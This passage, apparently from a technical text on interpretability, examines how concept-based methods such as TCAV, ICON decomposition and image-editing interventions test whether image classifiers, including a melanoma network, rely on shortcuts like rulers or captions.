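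This smoothing doesn't solve the problem of tiny effects. The gradient of photograph 4 points in the same direction as that of photograph 1 but is one-twentieth as long. S and τ are therefore both one-twentieth as large, and the two photographs get the same vote. The formula measures confidence in the sign of an effect, so a user who wants its size still has to report the sensitivities themselves or the change after a step of fixed length.

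### Captions of varying reliability

To test whether TCAV gives the right answer, we need a network that we already know uses certain evidence. Kim and colleagues approximated this with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. A network could learn to classify the images using the picture, the caption or both.

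They then tested each network on pictures without captions. Accuracy should fall for a network that had relied on the captions and stay high for one that had relied on the pictures. They also trained two CAVs for each class, one from ordinary pictures of the class and one from images with every pixel outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions and had high TCAV scores for the picture. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the picture. As the captions became less reliable, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose. The scores therefore matched the networks' behaviour for both classes, even though that behaviour was quite different.

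This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the ground truth is only approximate. Accuracy on images without captions shows that a network doesn't need captions, but not that it ignores them when they are present. A network that recognises cabs without captions might still change its answer if the caption read "cucumber". The concepts were also unusually easy to separate, since the caption and the object occupied different parts of the image.

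*Cause and Effect* (2021) later found a clear failure in a CNN trained on captioned pictures of dogs and cats. At the network's fifth layer, the paper tested the caption "cat" as the concept and "dog" as the class, which the data were designed to make incompatible. The directional derivative was positive for every image, so TCAV would have given a score of 1, indicating that the caption "cat" supports the label "dog". A non-linear concept classifier gave similar results. This test of one layer in one network doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a high score isn't sufficient evidence by itself.

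### What people learned from heat maps of the same networks

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the caption networks from heat maps made by two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw maps for one network, trained with either fully reliable or entirely random captions. In each of six tasks, the person looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on a ten-point scale. They also rated their own confidence.

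People who saw the heat maps correctly identified the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one heat-map method led people to the right answer, the other did not. In one case, the network relied mainly on the picture of the cab, but people who saw its heat maps thought the caption mattered more.

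The result is evidence against checking a network by looking at a few heat maps, even when the two possible cues are in different places. It is weaker evidence about how heat maps compare with TCAV, because the participants had to interpret pictures while the researchers read the TCAV result from a number. A fair comparison would give both kinds of explanation to similar users. Adebayo and colleagues later included TCAV in a blinded user study.

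### Grading damage to the retina

In their medical test, Kim and colleagues used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the same grades on visible signs, including microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Laser scars are an awkward case for the Relevance premise because they result from a doctor's earlier decision, like surgical ink on a skin lesion, yet doctors accept them as evidence for the grade.

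For grade 4, the concepts that doctors associate with the grade had high TCAV scores and an unrelated concept had a low one. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 when the correct grade was 1. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

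Kim and colleagues present the score as consistent with the network's errors, and it did lead an expert to a plausible fault, but the score is fairly loosely connected to those errors. The grade 1 score measures whether the sign raises the grade 1 logit, while the network makes the mistake because the grade 2 logit is higher still. A sign that raised only the grade 1 logit would make the mistake less common. The finding is consistent with a network that confuses the two grades, but showing that this sign causes the confusion would require changing it in the photographs and checking whether the network's grades change.

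### Two probe sets for one concept

So far, the example images have defined the concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of images matters. They used two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to train CAVs for the same 32 concepts in a CNN that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

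| Concept | AUC with ADE20k | AUC with Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

The similarity between the two CAVs averaged about 0.08 over all 32 concepts, so they were almost at right angles, even though both usually separated images with the concept from images without it quite well. A user who checked only a CAV's accuracy would have accepted either one. The two CAVs could still give similar TCAV scores, since a gradient can have a positive dot product with both, but the method doesn't ensure this.

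Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. They also used a method that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in an image. It explained "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when they used ADE20k, and by a plaything and a road when they used Pascal.

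They recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data. For the melanoma network, that means photographs from similar clinics and cameras rather than drawings of jagged outlines. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a screen door if screen doors are much harder for it to recognise. In their tests, concepts were often harder to learn than classes. The median score, adjusted for how often each label occurs, was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scene classes.

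The first recommendation has a drawback, because a probe set that resembles the training data may contain the same shortcuts. If most photographs of irregular borders include a ruler, the classifier can separate the two groups by detecting rulers, and the "border" CAV will partly represent rulers. Schnoor and colleagues encountered a similar problem in photographs of birds, where each attribute was more common in some species than in others, so a CAV based on all the images could partly represent species. As an alternative, they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaged the differences. The two kinds of CAV sometimes gave considerably different scores, a difference that smoothing the votes can't remove. For borders, one could compare irregular with regular outlines separately in photographs with and without a ruler, then average the two directions.

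### Different layers, different answers

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) identify three further properties of CAVs that can make a score misleading even when the user has chosen the images well. They studied ImageNet photographs, images of skin lesions, and Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with various colours and textures. They designed Elements themselves so that they knew which concepts defined each class.

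The first property is inconsistency across layers. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations of one layer, a₁, into those of a later layer, a₂. Two CAVs for the same concept, v₁ and v₂, are consistent if a step along either has the same effect:

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every image

Ordinary networks can hardly satisfy this condition. They commonly use a function that turns negative totals into zero. Adding 1 to a total of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a total of −3 changes nothing. The same step in the earlier layer therefore produces different steps in the later one, and no single v₂ can match them all. Nicolson and colleagues searched for the best-matching v₂ for "striped" in a network trained on ImageNet and still found a mismatch, although ordinary CAVs from the two layers matched better than random ones.

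The scores can even contradict each other. In Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the shape CAVs were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. To measure how often this happens, the researchers calculated

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers whose score is above the average for random CAVs, counting only significant results. It is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ImageNet network. Even splits were rare, at 5.5 and 2.1 per cent of cases, but 23 and 14 per cent of cases had a consistency of 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

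Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, so results can differ between layers without any of them being wrong. A user who tests only one layer won't see these differences, and reporting only the most favourable of several results is not a valid test of the network.

### Concepts that share a direction

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also represents a concept other than the one in its label. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles were red, and the two CAVs became slightly similar. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs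 for one concept. Entanglement can produce a false positive. In the second version, "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition.

Entanglement also affects concepts that exclude each other. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A step along the "red" CAV therefore also means "less blue and less green". This is harmless here, but a step towards "irregular border" might also mean "less likely to come from clinic B".

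The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and see whether the pattern makes sense. Another check, from Kim and colleagues, is to rank images by their similarity to a CAV and look at the top ones. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example images. If the photographs closest to an "irregular border" CAV all contain rulers, the user should choose new examples.

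Kim and colleagues also propose relative CAVs, which replace the random images with images of competing concepts. For instance, a classifier can separate stripes from dots and meshes, so that the CAV represents what distinguishes stripes from those textures. This allows finer comparisons, but a high score then means that the network responds to stripes as opposed to dots or meshes, and a different set of alternatives could produce a different score.

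### Concepts tied to a position

The last of the three properties is spatial dependence. Many layers of a CNN keep a grid of positions, with a set of numbers at each one, and a CAV has an entry for each number at each position. If all the striped objects in the probe set are on the left, the CAV can come to mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by calculating the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position:

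length at position (i, j) = √(v²ᵢⱼ₁ + v²ᵢⱼ₂ + … + v²ᵢⱼD)

where D is the count of numbers at each position. A map of these lengths shows which parts of the image can affect the sensitivity. Where the length is close to zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing, however strongly the network responds there.

They suggest inspecting this map and comparing it with what the concept should look like. The map should be fairly even for a ruler, which can lie anywhere, but not for dark corners. Spatial dependence can also be useful. In a version of Elements with the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while one for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. The two CAVs correctly showed that the network's response depended on position.

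### The checks on a melanoma network

Nicolson and colleagues then applied all three checks to a case much like the running example. They trained a CNN to identify melanoma in a public collection of skin photographs, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. For each concept, they used 70 images from another collection, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical features such as irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels. They added dark corners, dark borders around the photograph, and rulers as possible shortcuts, and labelled these themselves.

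With random images for contrast, the CAVs for clinical features were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The TCAV scores still looked reassuring, because irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and many scores agreed across layers. To improve the CAVs, the researchers replaced the random images with photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent.

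The similarity check then showed that features with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar CAVs. This is probably because both CAVs used the same "absent" images for contrast, and so partly represented whatever distinguished those images from the rest. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for the clinical features. The scores alone did not reveal this, because they looked much the same with either set.

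The CAVs for the shortcuts were more accurate, at 80 to 90 per cent. The CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the photograph, so the researchers randomly flipped some of the example images to remove any preference for one side. This raised the accuracy of all three CAVs and produced significant scores at more layers, though the dark-border map remained lopsided. There was weak evidence that dark corners influenced the network. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The CAVs at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the researchers had no reason to trust one layer over the other and could not say whether rulers affected the network's predictions.

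## Whether the network uses a concept or only encodes it

Showing that a network encodes a concept is not enough to establish the Use premise. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma network that encoded rulers, but they could not tell whether rulers affected its predictions.

A layer can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose that one activation, a₁, is high when the lesion has an irregular border, that another, a₂, is high when the photograph contains a ruler, and that the melanoma logit is

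z = 3a₁ + 0a₂ − 1

Anyone who looks at a₂ can tell whether there is a ruler, but no change in a₂ alters z.

Real networks encode a lot of information they don't use. Filters in the early layers respond to edges of every kind, including the ticks on a ruler, and training does little to remove features that do no harm. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) splits the activations of a CNN that detects faked faces into 16 concepts. Four of them had almost no effect on the output, including one that overlapped most with hair and another that overlapped most with the background.

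The standard test of whether a network encodes a concept is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that produces a CAV. TCAV also tests whether the network uses the concept, but correlations between concepts and labels can make the results of both methods misleading.

### Correlation in the audit set

Suppose a network classifies every photograph in an audit set correctly from the lesion's border alone. The set contains 100 melanomas, 80 of them photographed with a ruler, and 100 benign lesions, 20 of them with a ruler. Someone who sees only the melanoma logit and guesses "ruler" whenever it is positive will be right about 80 of the melanomas and 80 of the benign lesions. The network's output therefore predicts rulers with 80 per cent accuracy, even though the network does not respond to them, because rulers appear more often with melanomas in this set.

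A concept activation vector (CAV) for rulers trained on the same photographs would also partly represent melanoma, so moving the activations along it could raise the melanoma logit even though the network does not use rulers.

### How ICON divides up the variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring all the concepts and the label together. For each concept, it measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations across images that concept explains after accounting for the others.

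The method starts from two tables with one row per image. Table H holds the layer's activations. Table C holds the concepts, such as whether the photograph contains a ruler, with the label as an extra column. Every column is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A technique called partial least squares then looks for two lists of weights, u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

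Cov(Hu, Cv)

For each image, Hu is a weighted sum of activations and Cv is a weighted sum of concepts. The first pair of sums captures the strongest pattern that the two tables share. The method then subtracts from each table what its sum accounts for and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance. The activation sums, called components, are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up without double counting.

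The next step divides each component's variance among the original concepts. Suppose a component correlates at 0.8 with the melanoma label, and the label correlates at 0.6 with rulers. If the component tracks rulers only through the label, its correlation with rulers is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. On their own, rulers would explain 0.48², or 23 per cent, of the component's variance. ICON instead ranks the variables by the size of their weights in v, adds them to a regression in that order, and credits each one only with the additional variance it explains. The label comes first and explains 0.8², or 64 per cent. Rulers explain no further variance, so their share is zero.

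The data do not determine which variable should be assigned the shared variance. Rane and colleagues describe their rule as a convention, chosen to reduce false positives, but it could also hide a real shortcut. If a network uses both borders and rulers, and borders are not on the list, the label acts as a proxy for borders. When the label has the larger weight, the rule assigns it all the variance it shares with rulers, and the score for rulers comes out too low.

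Whatever the concepts and the label fail to explain is the unexplained share:

share of concept 1 + share of concept 2 + … + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

A large unexplained share can mean that the network has learned something missing from the list, or that it encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

### Simulated images with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small artificial images of coloured shapes, where they controlled what caused what. Of their 100 candidate concepts, only 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, although 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept in the process that generated the images.

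ICON and seven other methods, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV, then each received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

| Layer | Error of ICON | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
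| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON did better than its rivals, but its error of 0.22 means that it assigned 22 per cent of the total importance to the wrong variables. At the logit, which is a single number, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON.

The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the researchers defined true importance as a share of variance, which ICON estimates and probes and CAVs do not. They acknowledge that this affects the error scores. But when the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. The difference in scale can't explain that gap. ICON also needed only about 250 labelled images before its error levelled off, while the closest competitor needed about 5,000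 to reach the same error at the last hidden layer. This matters in medicine, where experts have often labelled concepts in only a few hundred images.

### A microscope lens the network had never seen

In the second experiment, Rane and colleagues took a public collection of skin photographs, removed every photograph with a visible microscope lens, and pasted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma photographs. They trained ten CNNs, varying the share of melanoma photographs with the lens from 0 to 90 per cent.

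They audited one of these networks, trained without any lenses, on nine sets of photographs in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. This network could not have learned that the lens was a sign of melanoma. In its last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in all nine sets. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent, and the two CAV scores stayed high throughout. (All these figures are shares of the importance given to nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, leaving out the unexplained part.)

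A method that always reported zero would pass this test, so results from the other networks are needed too. When the researchers audited all ten networks on the same photographs, ICON's figure for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent as the lens became more common in training. The networks' dependence on the lens also rose. The lens added 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of the network trained with it in 10 per cent of melanomas, and 7.0 points to the accuracy of the one trained with it in 90 per cent.

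The network trained without lenses and one trained with lenses in 40 per cent of its melanoma photographs both encoded the lens in their early layers, because it appeared in the audit photographs. The lens faded from the later layers of the first network but remained important up to the output of the second. Probes and CAVs showed only small and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

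The researchers treated the lens's true importance as zero because the network never saw a lens in training and so could not have learned to rely on one. The network could still react to a lens by accident, as it might to any strange object. Pasting the lens into photographs and recording the logit would test directly whether the lens has any effect.

The unexplained share was about 80 per cent or more at every hidden layer, and about 55 per cent at the output of the network trained without lenses. So even if every artifact on the list has a low score, we can infer little about artifacts that nobody listed.

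### Sex and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues then turned to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, where nobody knew the right answer. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binged with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the ICON analysis, sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing further. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it rated drinking and several health measures as important too, so its results left open whether the network had detected a real sign of drinking in the brain.

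To check, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were no longer correlated. Accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, eliminating about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing. This is good evidence for ICON's result, but the retrained network is a different network, and its remaining 3.3-point advantage could reflect a weak sign of drinking.

A second network estimated people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variance in the network's output to actual age and less than 1 per cent to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22 per cent unexplained. The probe's top concept after age was employment status. People retire as they get older, so any good estimate of age also indicates who is likely to be retired.

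The researchers tested the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, in two further ways. For the first test, they drew two groups of real people with the same distribution of ages. The concept kept its natural correlation with age in the first group but was uncorrelated with age in the second. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group. The second test checked whether the network's output still carried information about the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts.

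| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error without the link to age, in years | Output still carried information about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | Could not be tested | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Position of scanner table | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
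| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | Could not be tested | No |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The three concepts that passed the last test were the three that ICON ranked highest after age. That match is a little lucky, since blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a cutoff of 0.00625. The evidence against the probe's ranking is stronger, because neither test supported income, sex or employment status, which appeared only in the probe's top five.

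### Why explained variance does not prove use

A high ICON score in a hidden layer does not show that the output depends on the concept. In the simulation, where the true importance was known, features that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label held 32 to 46 per cent of the importance at the last hidden layer. They held only 1 or 2 per cent at the logit. Even a perfect decomposition of the hidden layer would have given that larger share to features that barely affected the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers.

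Even at the logit, a concept's share of the variance depends on how often the concept appears as well as how strongly it affects the output. If a ruler always adds d to the logit and appears in a proportion p of the photographs, independently of everything else, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d². Suppose d is 4 and everything else contributes a variance of 4. With rulers in half the photographs, they also contribute 4, or 50 per cent of the total. With rulers in one photograph in a hundred, their share is about 4 per cent, even though each ruler still adds 4 to the logit. A shortcut that is rare in the audit set can therefore have a small share of the variance and still ruin the predictions at a clinic where it is common.

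ICON's results also depend on which concepts the researchers label. If the network uses dark corners but the researchers have labelled only rulers, ICON can attribute to rulers variance that dark corners cause. The unexplained share may indicate that a concept is missing, but not which one. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend following up its findings with targeted tests. They also say it remains an open question when its results can be read as causal. ICON is best used to choose which concepts to test, and an intervention can then show whether the output depends on them.

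### Necessary and sufficient concepts

An intervention tests whether the network uses a concept by changing the concept and measuring the effect on the output. Removing the concept shows whether the prediction requires it, and adding it shows whether it is enough to produce the prediction.

*Cause and Effect* defines these relations for a whole collection of images. A concept is necessary for a class if every image that the network puts in the class shows the concept. It is sufficient if the network puts every image that shows the concept in the class. In the two negative relations, either the concept and the class never occur together, or every image has at least one of them. The paper derives these relations from the outputs of the network and a concept classifier, without editing any images. When the network was trained on photographs of dogs and cats with captions that always matched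 the animal, the caption "dog" scored 98 per cent as a necessary condition for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, none of the four relations was strong.

Such scores depend on which images are in the collection. If every melanoma in it has a ruler, rulers will appear necessary for a melanoma prediction, even if the network is accurate and ignores them. An intervention avoids this problem because it compares the network's outputs on two versions of the same photograph.

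Adding and removing a concept can give different answers about whether a network uses it. In two imaginary networks, an irregular border and a ruler each add 4 to the melanoma logit, and a positive logit means "melanoma". The lenient network starts from −2 and the strict network from −6.

| Photograph shows | Logit of the lenient network | Logit of the strict network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −6 |
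| Irregular border only | 2 | −2 |
| Ruler only | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 6 | 2 |

If someone removes the ruler from a photograph that shows both features, the lenient network still predicts melanoma, so a test that only removed rulers and counted changed labels would miss the network's reliance on them. But adding a ruler to a photograph with neither feature makes the network predict melanoma, so the ruler is sufficient but not necessary for that prediction. In the strict network, the ruler is necessary but not sufficient. Adding or removing the ruler changes the logit by 4 every time in both networks, so researchers should record the logit as well as the label.

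A swap removes one version of a feature and adds another in a single step, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letter markers on chest X-rays. Both images still contain a marker, so neither has an unnatural gap. But a swap doesn't show whether the effect came from removing the original version or adding the new one.

Researchers can also swap concepts between images inside the network. Vanian and colleagues separated the activations for each face into a neutral base and the amounts of the 16 concepts. They then combined the base from one image with the concept amounts from another and passed the result through the remaining layers. In 87.34 per cent of cases, the prediction matched that of the image that supplied the concepts. Randomly paired images would agree at least half the time because there are only two labels, "real" and "fake", but 87.34 per cent is still well above that level.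 This shows that the 16 concepts together largely determine the output, but not how much any one of them matters.

The researchers also corrected 99.8 per cent of the misclassified images by adding or removing chosen concepts. This shows that the concepts can change a prediction, but it is weak evidence that they caused the original mistakes, since a large enough change in a suitable direction would correct an error whatever its cause.

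### The spurious score

The spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in their study of unknown shortcuts, turns the adding test into a number. It starts with images that the network does not already assign to the shortcut's class:

spurious score = images that move to the shortcut's class when the shortcut is added ÷ images not in that class before

Suppose a team has 250 photographs, and the network labels 50 of them melanoma. The team leaves out those 50 because they already have that label, and adds a ruler to each of the other 200. The network now labels 180 of the 200 melanoma. The score is 180 / 200 = 0.9, so adding a ruler is nearly always enough to make this network predict melanoma.

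The ruler's score needs to be compared with the score for a blank strip of card of the same size. If the blank strip changes the classifier's output on 60 of the 200 photographs, then 0.3 of the ruler's score comes from covering part of the skin with any pale object, and only the rest is specific to rulers.

A low score is harder to interpret because it counts only changes of label. Swapping the marker in DeGrave and colleagues' negative X-ray raised the logit a lot but left it just below zero, so the image would have counted as unchanged. A network like the strict one above would also score 0 on photographs with neither feature, even though every ruler brings it closer to predicting melanoma.

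### Hiding a concept

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated the removing test. The user types the name of a concept, such as "smiling". A separate model trained to match images with text picks the 50 images that fit the description best and finds the patches of each image where the concept appears, usually about 7 per cent of them. The method hides those patches and measures

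effect = probability of the class in the original image − probability in the masked image

The method averages the effect over the images and divides by the standard deviation, so an erratic effect gets a low score. It doesn't need access to the network's activations.

Tokas and colleagues' scores agreed better with a reference standard than TCAV's did. For one CNN trained on celebrity faces, the rank correlation was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. But the team had created the standard by blacking out concepts and recording the change in probability, which is nearly the same as their own method. They recognised the problem and ran another experiment to address it.

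In that experiment, some of the training images had a coloured block at a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. Eleven classifiers were trained for each of two datasets, with the block in 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the images. As the block became more common, the classifiers could rely on it more in place of the real content, and they did worse on images without the block. Scores for real concepts should therefore fall as reliance on the block grows.

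The researchers correlated the average size of those scores with a measure of how well each classifier performed without the block. The paper describes this measure in one place as accuracy on clean images, and in another as the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy with the block. A good method should produce a strong positive correlation.

| Method | Celebrity faces | Everyday objects and scenes |
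|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |

Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant. The experiment is a fairer test than the first one because the researchers controlled the shortcut themselves, but it is still indirect. It shows that the scores for real concepts fall when the network relies on a shortcut instead. A user who saw only those scores would not learn what the shortcut was.

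### Cues that spread to other parts of a layer

Interventions inside a network can also miss a cue that the network uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after those cues are removed from a single location inside the network. They studied only cues whose removal from the picture itself lowered the logit.

They ran each network on two versions of an image, with and without a cue such as the background behind a bird. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the cue's location in the original image and replaced them with those from the version without the cue. They then let the network finish and calculated

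W = (original logit − logit after the replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue in the picture)

If the logit is 5 with the cue and 1 without it, the cue adds 4. A replacement that lowers the logit to 1.4 removes 3.6 of that 4, so W = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. One that lowers it only to 4.6 removes 0.4, so W = 0.1.

The replacement usually worked in early layers, but in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and network, it was largely ineffective from some point onward. The median point was between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had usually spread to other positions. This is expected in a CNN because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the one before, so a ruler in the corner can affect activations at the centre a few layers later.

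The network may still be using the ruler even if editing a late layer at the ruler's location does not change the melanoma logit. Editing the photograph itself is the safer test because every layer then receives the change.

### Changing the background

Placing an object on a random background separates it from its usual surroundings. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a single real scene, a mosaic of pieces of real scenes, or a scene from an image generator.

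They applied this to concept vectors, close relatives of CAVs, rather than to class predictions. Each vector marks where a concept such as "fox" appears in an image. The researchers compared the marked region with the object's true outline for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. If the vector represents only the fox, changing the background should make little difference.

Backgrounds of machinery reduced the match for most concepts, by as much as 38 per cent for boats with one of the two kinds of vector that Schwalbe and colleagues tested. Road backgrounds reduced the match for red foxes by only 0.9 or 2.4 per cent, depending on the kind of vector. This makes the example that especially worried them, a car failing to recognise an animal on the road, less alarming than it sounds. The match for street signs fell more, by 9.7 or 5.3 per cent, which is odd because most street signs are on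 roads.

A drop can come from the example images or from the network. If nearly all the example foxes stand in fields, the vector may partly represent fields. The researchers therefore trained new vectors on examples with random backgrounds. An improvement suggests that the examples caused the drop, as they probably did for cows and dogs. A drop that remains may come from the network's own activations. One new background per example image was enough for useful results, so the check takes little extra work.

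The same procedure can test whether the network uses a concept if it is applied to the class prediction. For the melanoma network, a team could cut out each lesion, place it on many samples of skin with and without rulers, and record the logit. Choosing the backgrounds at random removes the correlation between rulers and melanoma that misled the probe from the audit set.

### Edited photographs and real ones

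The main objection to all these tests is that an edited photograph may be unlike any the network will receive in use. If a CNN's training photographs of skin contained no solid black rectangles, its output may change because of the rectangle rather than what it covers. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that a flat patch can itself trigger a response from the network. Their method can fill a region in seven ways, including blur, noise and a change of hue, and it selects the one that seems to remove the concept best. Every option has drawbacks, though. Blurring, for example, looks more natural than a black patch but leaves much of the original colour.

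Controls can deal with much of this. If a black patch over the ruler changes the logit and identical patches elsewhere do not, the change is unlikely to come from the patch alone. Wang and Lu also discarded pairs of images in which the cue was still present, other content had changed substantially, or the edit had left obvious traces. Schwalbe and colleagues argue that pasted images need to look realistic only within small areas, because their method evaluates each region separately. That argument holds for their concept vectors but is weaker for a class prediction, which depends on the whole image.

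An unrealistic edit can also hide an effect. If the pasted ruler looks so artificial that the network does not encode it as a ruler, the logit will stay the same even if the network relies on real rulers. A linear probe trained on real rulers can help check for this. If the probe does not detect the pasted rulers, an unchanged logit is very weak evidence that the network does not rely on real ones.

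Edits may also change several concepts at once, which is harder to fix. Covering the edge of a lesion hides its shape, its colour and any hairs that cross it. Redrawing the edge to make it more irregular may also make the lesion less symmetrical. Tokas and colleagues warn that the model they use to locate concepts can confuse similar ones, and that their method can't handle concepts without a location, such as lighting. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which tests training methods on images where objects and shortcuts are controlled separately, found that reliance on a shortcut was easiest to reduce when the shortcut could be isolated from the object. Testing is probably easier in those cases too, because an editor can add or remove a ruler without changing the lesion, which isn't possible with the lesion's edge.

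Some tests need no image editing. In their brain-age study, Rane and colleagues compared real scans from different groups of people. This method requires suitable people to compare, and the researchers could not test employment status because the youngest age group contained no retired people. Researchers can also change the scene before taking a photograph, as in the study that photographed the same lesions with and without surgical ink. A clinic could photograph each lesion with and without a ruler, which would show whether rulers affect the network on that clinic's own patients and cameras.

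However, nobody can change the border of a real lesion. To test whether the melanoma network uses irregular borders, the intended concept, a team has to either edit photographs or compare different lesions, which rarely differ only in their borders. Showing that the network uses rulers is therefore easier than showing that it uses irregular borders.

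## Looking at the right object but using the wrong property

A lesion's colour and the shape of its border occupy the same pixels. If one clinic supplied most of the melanoma images in the training set, and its camera made brown pigment look darker than other cameras did, a network could score well by detecting dark pigment. Its heat maps would mark the lesion, as they would for a network that detected irregular borders, so they would not reveal that the Exclusivity premise had failed.

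A heat map can't separate the effect of an object's outline from that of its colour because it gives each pixel a single number. If a stretch of the border receives a score of 3, all 3 may come from the outline, all 3 from the colour, or 2 from one and 1 from the other.

### A zero that the network read as a nine

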